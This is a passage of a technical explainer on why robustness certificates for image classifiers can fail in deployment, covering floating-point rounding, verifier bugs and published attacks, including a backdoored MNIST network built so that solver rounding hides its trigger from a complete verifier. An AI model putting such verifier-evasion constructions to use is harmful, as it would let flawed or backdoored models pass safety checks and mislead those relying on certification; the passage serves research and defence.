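# Where robustness proofs for machine-learning models stop holding in deployed systems

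## What a robustness certificate proves and what it takes for granted

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers began building these proofs because a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can change the answer of even a very accurate classifier. The proof applies to a mathematical function, but a deployed system runs software and hardware that only approximate that function. An image classifier, for example, may decode a file, resize the picture, multiply rounded numbers on a particular chip and output the winning class. Even if the proof is correct, the deployed system can therefore change its answer within the certified distance.

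A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and choosing the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to get a wrong answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the usual attack on images, in which the altered image looks the same to a person but the network assigns it to a different class. Most early defences were heuristic, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. The main reason for wanting a proof is that even when one attack fails, another might succeed.

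Two norms are commonly used to measure how slight a change is. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single value. A radius means very little unless its norm is stated. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 intensity steps, ten pixels by 80 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by 8 steps at once. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, that change has an L2 norm of about 1.74.

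### The property

Write $f(x)$ for the vector of scores that the network computes for input $x$. The network is robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every $x'$,

$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \arg\max_i f(x')_i=\arg\max_i f(x)_i .$$

The same condition is often easier to work with when stated in terms of margins. Let $c$ be the class that wins at $x$, and let $m_j(x')=f(x')_c-f(x')_j$ be the margin over another class $j$. If every margin stays above zero throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, the predicted class cannot change there. The ball contains infinitely many points, so testing them one at a time cannot prove that the margins stay positive.

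A robustness certificate proves that a network's prediction stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of one input, whether or not that prediction is correct. Benchmarks therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate.

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these standard definitions. Many useful methods are sound but incomplete, so an input they fail to certify may still be robust.

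### How the proofs work

A verifier analyzes the network's computation step by step. Most of these networks use an activation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The whole network therefore consists of linear pieces that meet where some ReLU switches on or off. Complete verifiers often encode this structure for a general-purpose solver. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, while a mixed-integer linear programming solver gives each uncertain ReLU an on/off variable. Both search for a point in the ball with a negative margin, and a proof that none exists is the certificate. The problem is NP-complete, so running times can grow very quickly. Incomplete verifiers only compute bounds. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with a range and passes the ranges through the layers.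 This is fast, but the bounds are loose because ranges don't record how quantities depend on each other. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places $x-x$ anywhere between −1 and 1. Linear bounds reduce this looseness by keeping two linear functions of the input for each neuron, one that stays below its value and one that stays above. Branch-and-bound then restores completeness by splitting the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and bounding each case separately. Linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors gave the best results this year, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

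Lipschitz-based certification replaces the step-by-step reasoning with a single number. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves by more than $L$ times the distance that its input moves. If $L_j$ is such a constant for the margin over class $j$, then $m_j(x')\ge m_j(x)-L_j\varepsilon$ everywhere in the ball, and the certifier only has to check, for every competing class, that

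$$m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon .$$

Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the check takes milliseconds per input. The difficult part is finding a Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound for the network, but this bound can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this overestimate by building a network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths exactly, and other operations whose constant is 1.

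Randomised smoothing changes the classifier in order to make it provable. Take any base classifier, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, and return the class that the base classifier picks most often. Let $p$ be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability of that top class under the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every change with L2 length below

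$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. Their argument looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with $p$. It turns out to be a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change $\delta$, and for that classifier the probability of the top class falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. This stays above one half exactly as long as $\|\delta\|_2<R$. (A version with a separate bound $q$ for the runner-up class gives $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q))$, which is the same number when $q=1-p$.) The proof needs no assumption about the inside of the base classifier. But nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. The certifier estimates it from samples and accepts a small, chosen probability that the estimate,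 and with it the certificate, is wrong.

The three approaches scale to networks of very different sizes. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of the 2026 competition, with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 of 200 questions within a limit of 100 seconds each. It also proved all 18 properties of a 138-million-parameter image network, though some of those properties let the attacker change only a single pixel. On vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, it proved only 123 of 200 properties, so parameter count alone doesn't reliably predict difficulty. Lipschitz certification scales to much larger networks. Hu and colleagues trained networks of one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the larger one reaches a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

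Smoothing works with any network, given enough compute to run it many times per input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use 2,000 passes through the network per image and report a certified accuracy of 56.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.14. Their architecture differs from that of Hu and colleagues and their smoothing guarantee is statistical, so the two percentages can't be compared cleanly, but the difference suggests why people accept the extra computation.

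### The function that runs

None of these theorems mentions a file, a chip or a library. The deployed decision depends on all of them:

$$\text{decision}(\text{file})=\arg\max_i\; r\big(P(\text{file});\,\theta,\,E\big)_i .$$

Here $P$ is the preprocessing, which turns the received file into the model input $x=P(\text{file})$; $\theta$ denotes the weights; and $E$ is the execution environment, meaning the number format, order of operations, libraries, hardware and batch size (how many inputs the system processes together). Szász and colleagues write $r$ for the deployed network, which is what the machine computes when it runs $f$ in $E$. The theorem covers a shorter expression, $\arg\max_i f(x;\theta)_i$, for $x$ in a ball.

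| Stage | In the deployed system | In the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Received file | Bytes, for example a JPEG | Absent |
| Preprocessing $P$ | Decoder, resizer, normalisation | Absent |
| Model input $x$ | Numbers that the format can represent | Any real vector within $\varepsilon$ of the given one |
| Network | $r(x;\theta,E)$, with rounding | $f(x;\theta)$, exact |
| Highest score | Largest of the rounded scores | Largest of the exact scores |

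A deployed smoothed classifier also includes the program that generates the noise, and the network runs once for each noisy copy of $x$.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Because $f$ and $r$ differ, soundness has two meanings. A method is theoretically sound if every certificate it issues is true of the theoretical model $f$, which uses exact real arithmetic. It is practically sound if every certificate it issues is true of the deployed model $r$, whatever output the environment can produce. Some environments give different outputs on different runs, so Szász and colleagues treat $r(x;\theta,E)$ as the set of all outputs that occur with non-zero probability. They require the margins to hold for every member of that set, at every representable input in the ball. They know of no verifier that is practically sound when the environment varies from run to run.

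A more precise verifier would not solve this. A verifier that computes in exact arithmetic proves a true statement about $f$, but the running model rounds its calculations and so does not compute $f$ exactly. Murray distinguishes rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the certifier's own calculation. Exact fractions, or intervals that always round outwards, address only the certifier's rounding. The certifier can still issue a *false certificate*, which means it approves an input although the running model classifies some input within the radius differently.

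The organisers of the verification competition faced the same problem. To settle a dispute between a tool that claims a proof and one that claims a counterexample, they have to run the network on the counterexample, and that run involves rounding. Ladner and colleagues now fix one reference environment, including software versions. A counterexample that satisfies the specification exactly in that environment can refute another tool's proof. One that satisfies the input conditions exactly but misses the output conditions by up to $10^{-4}$ still earns points but cannot refute a proof. The organisers call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that the reference run need not match the real-number arithmetic that many verification algorithms assume. For inputs very close to a boundary, the verdict therefore depends on the software in the reference environment.

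Theoretical soundness is a claim about a verifier's algorithm, and the program that implements the algorithm can have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer out of more than 3,000.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, as a significand of limited length multiplied by a power of two. Double precision uses 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significand, which with an implied leading bit gives 53 significant binary digits. Single precision uses 32 bits and gives 24 digits. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. From $2^{53}$ up to $2^{54}$, double-precision numbers lie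 2 apart, so $2^{53}+1$ has no representation and the machine rounds it to $2^{53}$. The result of a sum then depends on which addition comes first:

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1 .$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. It can also depend on the precision. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, evaluated from left to right, is 1 in real arithmetic and in double precision but 0 in single precision. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which Hu and colleagues trained their billion-parameter networks, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

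A neuron mostly computes a long sum of products, often with hundreds or thousands of terms. A single processor thread may add them from left to right. A graphics processor splits the sum among many threads and combines the partial results in an order that can depend on the hardware, the library and the batch size. Because each step is rounded, the same weights and input can give slightly different scores on two machines, and sometimes in two runs on the same machine. These differences are usually tiny. One rounding in single precision changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, and most certified inputs have a much larger margin than that. The differences become a problem when the margin is nearly zero, or when someone has built a network that magnifies them.

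### What has to be true outside the proof

When something outside the theorem goes wrong, the result need not be a false proof. Rounding inside a certifier can produce one. A compiler that alters the network leaves the proof true of a function that nobody runs any more, and a memory error in an image library lies beyond anything that a proof about the network could have excluded. A certificate carries over to a deployed system if these assumptions hold:

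- The network computes in real arithmetic, or somebody has bounded its rounding errors and subtracted them from the margin. The Lipschitz inequality has no direct counterpart in floating point, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.
- The environment is known. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds do cover the deployed output when the verifier follows the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the deployed network. This is of no use to someone who does not know which order the server will choose.
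- The noise is truly random. The smoothing theorem is about independent draws from an exact Gaussian over the real numbers, whereas a computer has a deterministic generator and a finite stock of floating-point values.
- The weights and the code stay as they were at the time of the proof. Engineers routinely compile a network for a new chip or store its weights with fewer bits, and each of these steps replaces the certified function with another one.
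- The distance that matters is the distance at the model's input. The attacker sends a file and the theorem measures $x$, so a certificate limits what the attacker can do only as far as somebody knows how changes to the file pass through $P$.

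## Rounding errors that refute certificates near the decision boundary

The assumption of exact arithmetic can fail even for a classifier with no hidden layers. A binary linear classifier computes a single score, $w\cdot x+b$, and picks the class from its sign. The inputs with a score of zero form a flat decision boundary, so the certified radius at $x$ is the L2 distance from $x$ to that boundary:

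$$R=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

In real arithmetic, this formula gives the largest radius $R$ such that every input closer than $R$ keeps its class. If a program computes a radius $\tilde R$ slightly larger than $R$, an adversarial input can lie at a distance between $R$ and $\tilde R$.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits. Take $w=(1,1)$, $b=0$ and $x=(1,1)$, so the score is 2. The norm of $w$ is $\sqrt2=1.41421\ldots$, which the computer stores as 1.41. It then divides 2 by 1.41, gets 1.4184…, and rounds that to $\tilde R=1.42$. The true radius is about 1.4142. The point $x'=(-0.001,-0.001)$ has a score of −0.002, so it belongs to the other class. Its distance from $x$ is $1.001\times\sqrt2\approx1.4156$, which is between the true radius and the computed one, so the certificate for 1.42 is false.

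The rounding error here came from the certifier's square root and division. The classifier computes both scores exactly, so the certificate is false even for the theoretical model. Rounding in the network's execution can also produce false certificates and needs a separate fix.

### Finding inputs in the gap

Double precision keeps about sixteen decimal digits, so the gap is usually far too narrow for an ordinary attack to hit. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, developed a search for it. They start at $x$ and move a distance $\tilde R$ in the direction that reaches the boundary soonest, which is along $w$ for a linear classifier. They then sample thousands of representable vectors near that displacement, shifting each coordinate by at most two floating-point steps. The attack succeeds if one of these vectors changes the class and has length at most $\tilde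 R$.

Computing the length also involves rounding, so they use two threat models. In the weak model, an attack counts if the length is within $\tilde R$ according to ordinary floating-point arithmetic. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true length has to be within $\tilde R$. In the three-digit example, the point $(-0.0045,-0.0045)$ is about 1.4206 away from $x$, outside the certified 1.42. But the computer rounds each difference of 1.0045 to 1.00 and gets a length of 1.41, so the point would count as a successful attack in the weak model but not in the strong one. Only success in the strong model guarantees that an attack refutes the certificate as a mathematical statement.

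| Certificate | Classifier | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | About 50% | About 5% |
| Exact radius | Linear classifiers trained on pairs of digits | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN | Network with one hidden unit, digits 0 and 1 | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Mixed-integer solver | Network with 100 hidden units, ordinary training | 15.83% | Not tested |
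| Mixed-integer solver | Same size, hidden weights forced to be positive | 60.76% | Not tested |

The rate should be zero in every row. The random classifiers level off at about 50% because rounding makes the computed radius too large about half the time, and only an overestimate leaves a gap. The researchers trained 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of digits in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten numerals. The 23.24% is for the classifier that tells 1 from 5, and the weak rate was below 7% on 41 of the 45 pairs. In the strong model, the attack worked on 11 pairs. Each pair had about 2,000 test images, so the highest strong rate, 0.16%, amounts to about three images.

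The errors behind these attacks are tiny. In one example, where pixels range from 0 to 255, the certified radius is 333.6087764918925. An adversarial image at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924 changes the model's prediction from 1 to 0. Jin and colleagues also report rounding errors as large as $10^3$, but in a linear model they built to produce them, with weights of $3.3\times10^{-9}$ and a bias of $3.3\times10^{9}$. The true radius in that model is more than $3\times10^{16}$, so an error of a thousand is still less than one part in a trillion. The example shows that subtracting a fixed amount, such as 0.1, from every radius would not always be enough to make the certificates valid.

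### Putting an image at the certified distance

Neural networks rarely have a simple formula for the exact radius, but a complete verifier is meant to find it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020, published at the Static Analysis Symposium in 2021), Jia and Rinard used this capability to attack networks without altering their weights.

They start with a continuity argument. For a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, let $g(x)$ be the smallest margin anywhere in the ball around $x$. If the network is continuous, so is $g$. It is positive at a robust input and negative at an input that the network puts in another class. Between the two inputs, $g$ therefore takes arbitrarily small positive values, including values below the network's rounding error. So unless a network gives the same answer everywhere, it has inputs that are robust in exact arithmetic but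 have almost no margin.

Jia and Rinard found such inputs for MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. The search has three steps:

1. They darken a test image by multiplying all its pixels by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. By repeatedly querying the verifier, they look for an $\alpha$ at which it still returns "robust", although it no longer does so when they lower $\alpha$ by less than $10^{-7}$.
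2. They use the verifier to find the image in the surrounding ball with almost the smallest margin. In exact arithmetic this image should still keep its class, but only just.
3. They add random changes of at most $2\times10^{-7}$ to patches of that image, keep the changes that reduce the running network's margin, and stay inside the ball. If the margin drops below zero, the certificate is false of the deployed model.

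The last step works because the computed scores are not smooth at this scale. When the researchers changed one pixel by up to $10^{-6}$, the scores jumped irregularly, even though no ReLU switched on or off. The theoretical model is linear when no ReLU switches, so the jumps must come from rounding.

Each of the two test networks had two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across an image, followed by two ordinary layers. One network classified MNIST digits, with an L-infinity radius of 0.1. The other classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 2/255. For each data set, the researchers drew 32 images that the verifier had certified. They ran the same weights with five methods of computing the convolutions, all available in PyTorch.

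| Convolution method | False certificates on MNIST, of 32 | False certificates on CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
| Default method, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of the 320 cases were refuted. Of these, 32 used the Winograd method, which rearranges a convolution to run faster but makes larger rounding errors. The verifier, weights and starting images are the same in every row, so the differences come from how the network runs. But Gurobi also rounds its own calculations, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of each failure is due to the solver and how much to the network.

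Many of the failed searches ended because the solver timed out and left an image with a fairly large margin, so the failures are not evidence that the other certificates were sound. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the margin from the second step was below $8.3\times10^{-7}$ on the running network. In 18 of those cases, the image had already changed class before anyone added noise.

Jin and colleagues describe their attack as stronger because it uses unaltered test images, whereas the other attack darkens an image until it sits at the edge of a fixed radius. However, they adjust the radius instead. They first find an adversarial image, then ask the verifier to certify a radius equal to its computed distance. The mixed-integer solver approved 1,531 of 9,671 such requests for the normally trained network. Since each attack adjusts either the image or the radius, neither result measures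 how often certificates fail for ordinary images at a radius chosen in advance.

False certificates are harder to produce this way with incomplete verifiers, because their loose bounds leave some margin for error. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, on the same MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the darkened versions near the boundary, all of which MIPVerify had certified.

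### Weights chosen to defeat the verifier

That protection disappears when the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network whose last hidden neuron, $u$, stays at zero in exact arithmetic for every input in the ball, and they set its bias to the highest value for which this holds. The network's two scores are $u$ and the constant $10^{-7}$, so the constant should always be higher. CROWN proved that $u$ stays at zero and certified the network. On a real machine, rounding can push $u$ above $10^{-7}$, which changes the predicted class. Jia and Rinard found inputs that cause this for all five convolution methods.

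Verifiers save time by merging layers whose ReLUs are always on, and the mismatch arises because the merged weights round differently from the original layers. A score of $10^{-7}$ would look suspicious to an inspector, so the attacker can multiply the scores by $10^7$, limit them to the range from −2 to 2, and spread both constants over several layers with factors such as 0.1 and 10.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, aimed at the arithmetic inside the solver. Their network contains a neuron that adds three terms: a large number $\omega$, its negative and a bias of 1. For some inputs the true sum is

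$$\omega-\omega+1=1.$$

If a program adds the 1 before subtracting, it can lose the 1 for any $\omega$ above $2^{53}$, as in the earlier example of the order of addition. The deployed network always adds the bias last, so it gets the right answer. The solver rearranges the problem by its own heuristics, many of them proprietary, and can lose the 1. If it does, it treats the neuron as permanently off and leaves whatever the neuron controls out of the analysis.

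The researchers tested MIPVerify with three widely used solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. They combined 500 settings of another parameter with 17 values of $\omega$, from $2^{54}$ to $2^{70}$. The network changes its answer in the middle of the input range, and the verifier had to check the entire range. None of the solvers found this change in any of the 8,500 combinations. Weights of $2^{54}$ are easy to spot, so the researchers also spread the factor over 20 or 50 layers, which reduces the typical weight to about 6.5 or 2.1 respectively. The attack still worked every time for $\omega>2^{54}$, and in more than 92% of networks at $\omega=2^{54}$.

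They then used this neuron as the switch for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input pattern triggers, in an MNIST network trained to be robust. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the modified network shifts its answer by one digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is zero in every MNIST image, and the verifier was checking an L-infinity radius of 0.1, so the ball around every image contains inputs that trigger the backdoor. The correct adversarial error, the share of test images for which some input in the ball gets a wrong answer, was therefore 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

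In this attack, the deployed model behaves as the theoretical model does, and the verifier is wrong about both. Ordinary attack programs found adversarial inputs that the verifier missed. One common gradient attack found them for more than 30% of images, and another attack for more than 90%. With a more complicated trigger covering a three-by-three patch, both programs succeeded on less than 3% of images, as they did on the original network.

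Szász and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on other tools. ReluVal, which propagates intervals, correctly identified the simple network's behaviour. Neurify approved the backdoored network on all 1,000 images tested, but signs of other bugs make that result hard to interpret. Nnenum wrongly approved 180 of 980 images, and RefinePoly wrongly approved 33 of 980. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly, whose bounds are designed to account for rounding, with a mixed-integer solver whose arithmetic is not designed to do so. The researchers note that sound verifiers based purely on bound propagation don't have this solver problem.

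*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) shows that an earlier Lipschitz-based certifier can go wrong on a network with two weights. The network's scores are $tx$ and $-tx$, where $t$ is tiny, so the class depends only on the sign of $x$. Because of rounding, the certifier computes a Lipschitz bound $L_j$ of 0, although a safe bound is about $7.3\times10^{-12}$. The test $m_j(x)>L_j\varepsilon$ then passes at any radius $\varepsilon$ whenever the margin $m_j(x)$ is positive.

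### Are these errors too small to matter?

An error only in the thirteenth decimal place of a certified radius makes almost no practical difference to a user. An image at distance 333.6087764918924 does no more harm than one at 333.6087764918926, which the certificate never ruled out.

For a fixed model that somebody trained honestly, I think this objection is mostly right.

The attacks on networks that weren't designed to mislead the verifier needed either an image extremely close to the decision boundary or a radius chosen to match a known adversarial image. The random changes in Jia and Rinard's last step are about 20,000 times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the image in that format would normally erase them. Murray later searched ordinary 8-bit test images at standard radii and found no false certificates on three normally trained networks.

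Nobody proved in advance that the rounding errors in those networks would be small. Their size depends on the weights, the number of operations and the number format, and a verifier that assumes real arithmetic examines only the weights. Jia and Rinard point to an earlier report that MIPVerify, without any attacker involved, returned "not a number" on networks from which engineers had removed some of the weights.

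The objection fails when an adversary supplies the weights. The trigger in Zombori and colleagues' backdoor is a pixel change of just over 0.05 inside a certified radius of 0.1, which is a large violation. The scenario is also realistic. A company might run a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier, or a public authority might require a certificate before approving a product. In both cases, the party with a reason to cheat chooses the weights. In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system that used robustness certificates, so all of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations.

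### Rounding outwards

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of certifying a slightly smaller radius than the verifier approved, because no existing analysis shows how much smaller the radius must be, and an attacker who controls the weights can increase the rounding error beyond any fixed margin.

Interval arithmetic computes the allowance instead of guessing it. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For subtraction, with $\downarrow$ and $\uparrow$ for the two directions of rounding, the rule is

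$$[a_1,a_2]-[b_1,b_2]=[\,\downarrow(a_1-b_2),\ \uparrow(a_2-b_1)\,].$$

The true result always stays inside the interval. On the three-digit computer, $\sqrt2$ becomes $[1.41,1.42]$, and dividing 2 by that interval gives $[1.40,1.42]$. The certifier issues the lower end, 1.40, which is below the true radius of 1.4142. This loses about 1% of the radius, but in double precision the loss for such a short calculation would be around the sixteenth digit.

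Jin and colleagues prove that this works for any certificate formula that is sound in real arithmetic, provided each operation in it has an interval version of this kind. When they applied it to their random linear classifiers, the success rate of their attack fell to zero in both threat models. They didn't test it on neural networks. Their theorem also takes the classifier's score at $x$ as given, so it repairs the certifier's arithmetic but does not bound the rounding errors a deployed network makes elsewhere in the ball.

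Covering the network's rounding errors as well requires bounding the error in every operation, which depends on how the operation is implemented. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip can invalidate the analysis, and they ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

Another suggested fix is to make the network's arithmetic coarse enough that rounding can remove the errors. If every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the machine's error never exceeds 0.004, rounding the computed sum to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact value, whatever order the machine added the terms in. This restricts the network to a limited set of weights and activations.

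Zombori and colleagues also offer a defence against their own attack that needs less computation. They change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same, but the two huge terms no longer cancel, and the leftover is far larger than the 1 that the solver previously rounded away. About half the time the leftover is negative and the backdoor stays off permanently. Otherwise the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it, and with Gurobi it did so on 98.3% of test images. The defence is specific to this construction, and the researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

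### Which verifiers account for rounding now

Murray's 2026 survey of related work shows that most current verifiers still assume real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

| Rounding that the method covers | Tools |
|---|---|
| In the network's execution | DeepZ and DeepPoly (both in the ERAN package), FMIPVerify, QNNVerifier |
| In the tool's own calculation | PyRAT |
| None | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2, NNV |

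Murray's own Lipschitz-based certifier is also in the top row. Speed and scale are the main reasons for this split. ERAN's GPU version loses nothing to rounding in double precision. In single precision, which Murray uses as the deployment format, its standard analysis certified and correctly classified at most 0.02% of test images on four of five models. FMIPVerify's published tests use images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

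In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) check the program code that computes the network, including its floating-point operations. Their largest benchmark network has about 170,000 parameters. According to Murray, the general-purpose software verifiers solve few of the problems.

PyRAT rounds outwards on an ordinary processor, but its graphics-processor version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the direction of rounding. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) compared several tools on nine problems from the 2025 verification competition. Tsao and Talbot switched off the preliminary attacks that many tools run before attempting a proof. PyRAT on a graphics processor then wrongly reported two networks as safe, and α,β-CROWN made the same two mistakes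 on an ordinary processor. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding but do not trace them to particular operations. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition, where its attacks were switched on. PyRAT's outward-rounding version gave no wrong answers but settled only one of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, which rounds outwards on a graphics processor, settled two.

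## A formally verified certifier that still issues false certificates

Exact fractions remove rounding from a certifier's own calculations, and a machine-checked proof can rule out bugs in its code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray used both in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in prover checks code against a specification. Murray later ran the certified networks in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and found false certificates.

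The certifier uses the Lipschitz check that $m_j(x)>L_j\varepsilon$ for every competing class $j$. It computes the constants $L_j$ once per network, and each check then takes about 8 milliseconds.

The design comes from an earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. That certifier's code had three faults: the rounding error that produced a Lipschitz bound of 0, and two ordinary bugs. One of the bugs is in the estimate of how far a matrix $M$ can stretch a vector. The program repeatedly multiplies a vector by $M^\top M$ and divides the result by its length to rescale it to length 1, adding $10^{-9}$ to the length first to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are tiny, the length can be smaller than $10^{-9}$, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated stretch comes out too small.

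Tobler and colleagues exploited this on an MNIST network that had no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled them in the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The old certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

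The remaining bug was in how the program compared scores. If all the scores were equal, it certified the input at every radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.

### What the Dafny proof covers

The specification describes a network as a list of matrices of real numbers, with a ReLU after every layer except the last. By the main theorem, if the final check approves a list of scores $y$ at radius $\varepsilon$, then for every network $N$ for which the constants $L_j$ are valid, and every input $x$ with $N(x)=y$, no input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets a different class.

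A separate part of the proof shows that the computed constants are upper bounds. The old method could not guarantee this even without bugs, because its estimates approach the true value from below. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a largest stretch of 2. Starting from (1, 1), the old method gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997, so the constant is too small if it stops at any of these.

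Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches from above. It starts with $A_0=M$, computes $A_{k+1}=A_k^\top A_k$, and relies on the inequality

$$\|M\|\le\|A_n\|_F^{1/2^n},$$

where $\|M\|$ is the largest stretch and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the same matrix, the bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001, so stopping early is safe. The program cuts the numbers off after 16 decimal places to keep the fractions short, and adds a bound on what it cut off. It also rounds every square root upwards.

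This caution barely reduces the number of certificates. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certifies 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. But computing the constants with exact fractions is slow. It took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

Like any proof, this one has a trusted base, the parts it assumes are correct without proving them. These include the Dafny tools and a few textbook facts of linear algebra, stated as axioms. The most important assumption here is that the network never rounds, which is built into the specification. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. The theorem applies only if the certifier receives the network's exact outputs, but in practice it receives scores that the running network has already rounded.

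### False certificates at very small radii

The attack by Jia and Rinard relied on verifiers that can locate the decision boundary almost exactly. A Lipschitz certifier is much less precise because it uses one constant for the whole input space, so it usually overestimates how quickly the margin can fall. That overestimate might also cover rounding errors, but this isn't guaranteed.

It only covers some of them. Suppose rounding changes any margin by at most $e$, and the deployed model puts some input $x'$ at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$ in class $j$. The computed margin over $j$ at $x'$ is then zero or less, so the exact margin there is at most $e$. If the exact margin rises at an average rate $s$ on the way from $x'$ to $x$, it is at most $e+s\varepsilon$ at $x$, and the computed margin at $x$ is at most $2e+s\varepsilon$. The certifier can wrongly approve $x$ only if this is more than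 $L_j\varepsilon$. When $L_j$ is larger than $s$, that means

$$\varepsilon<\frac{2e}{L_j-s}.$$

A cautious constant makes the range of vulnerable radii narrower, but doesn't eliminate it unless $e$ is zero.

Murray searched this range on the three networks from the original evaluation, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The search starts from a test image and uses a standard attack program to find a point on the other side of the decision boundary. A binary search along the line between them then finds two points, $x$ and $x'$, that the deployed model classifies differently, although the certifier approves $x$ at a radius equal to the distance between them. Finally, the search moves $x$ outwards as long as the certifier still approves it.

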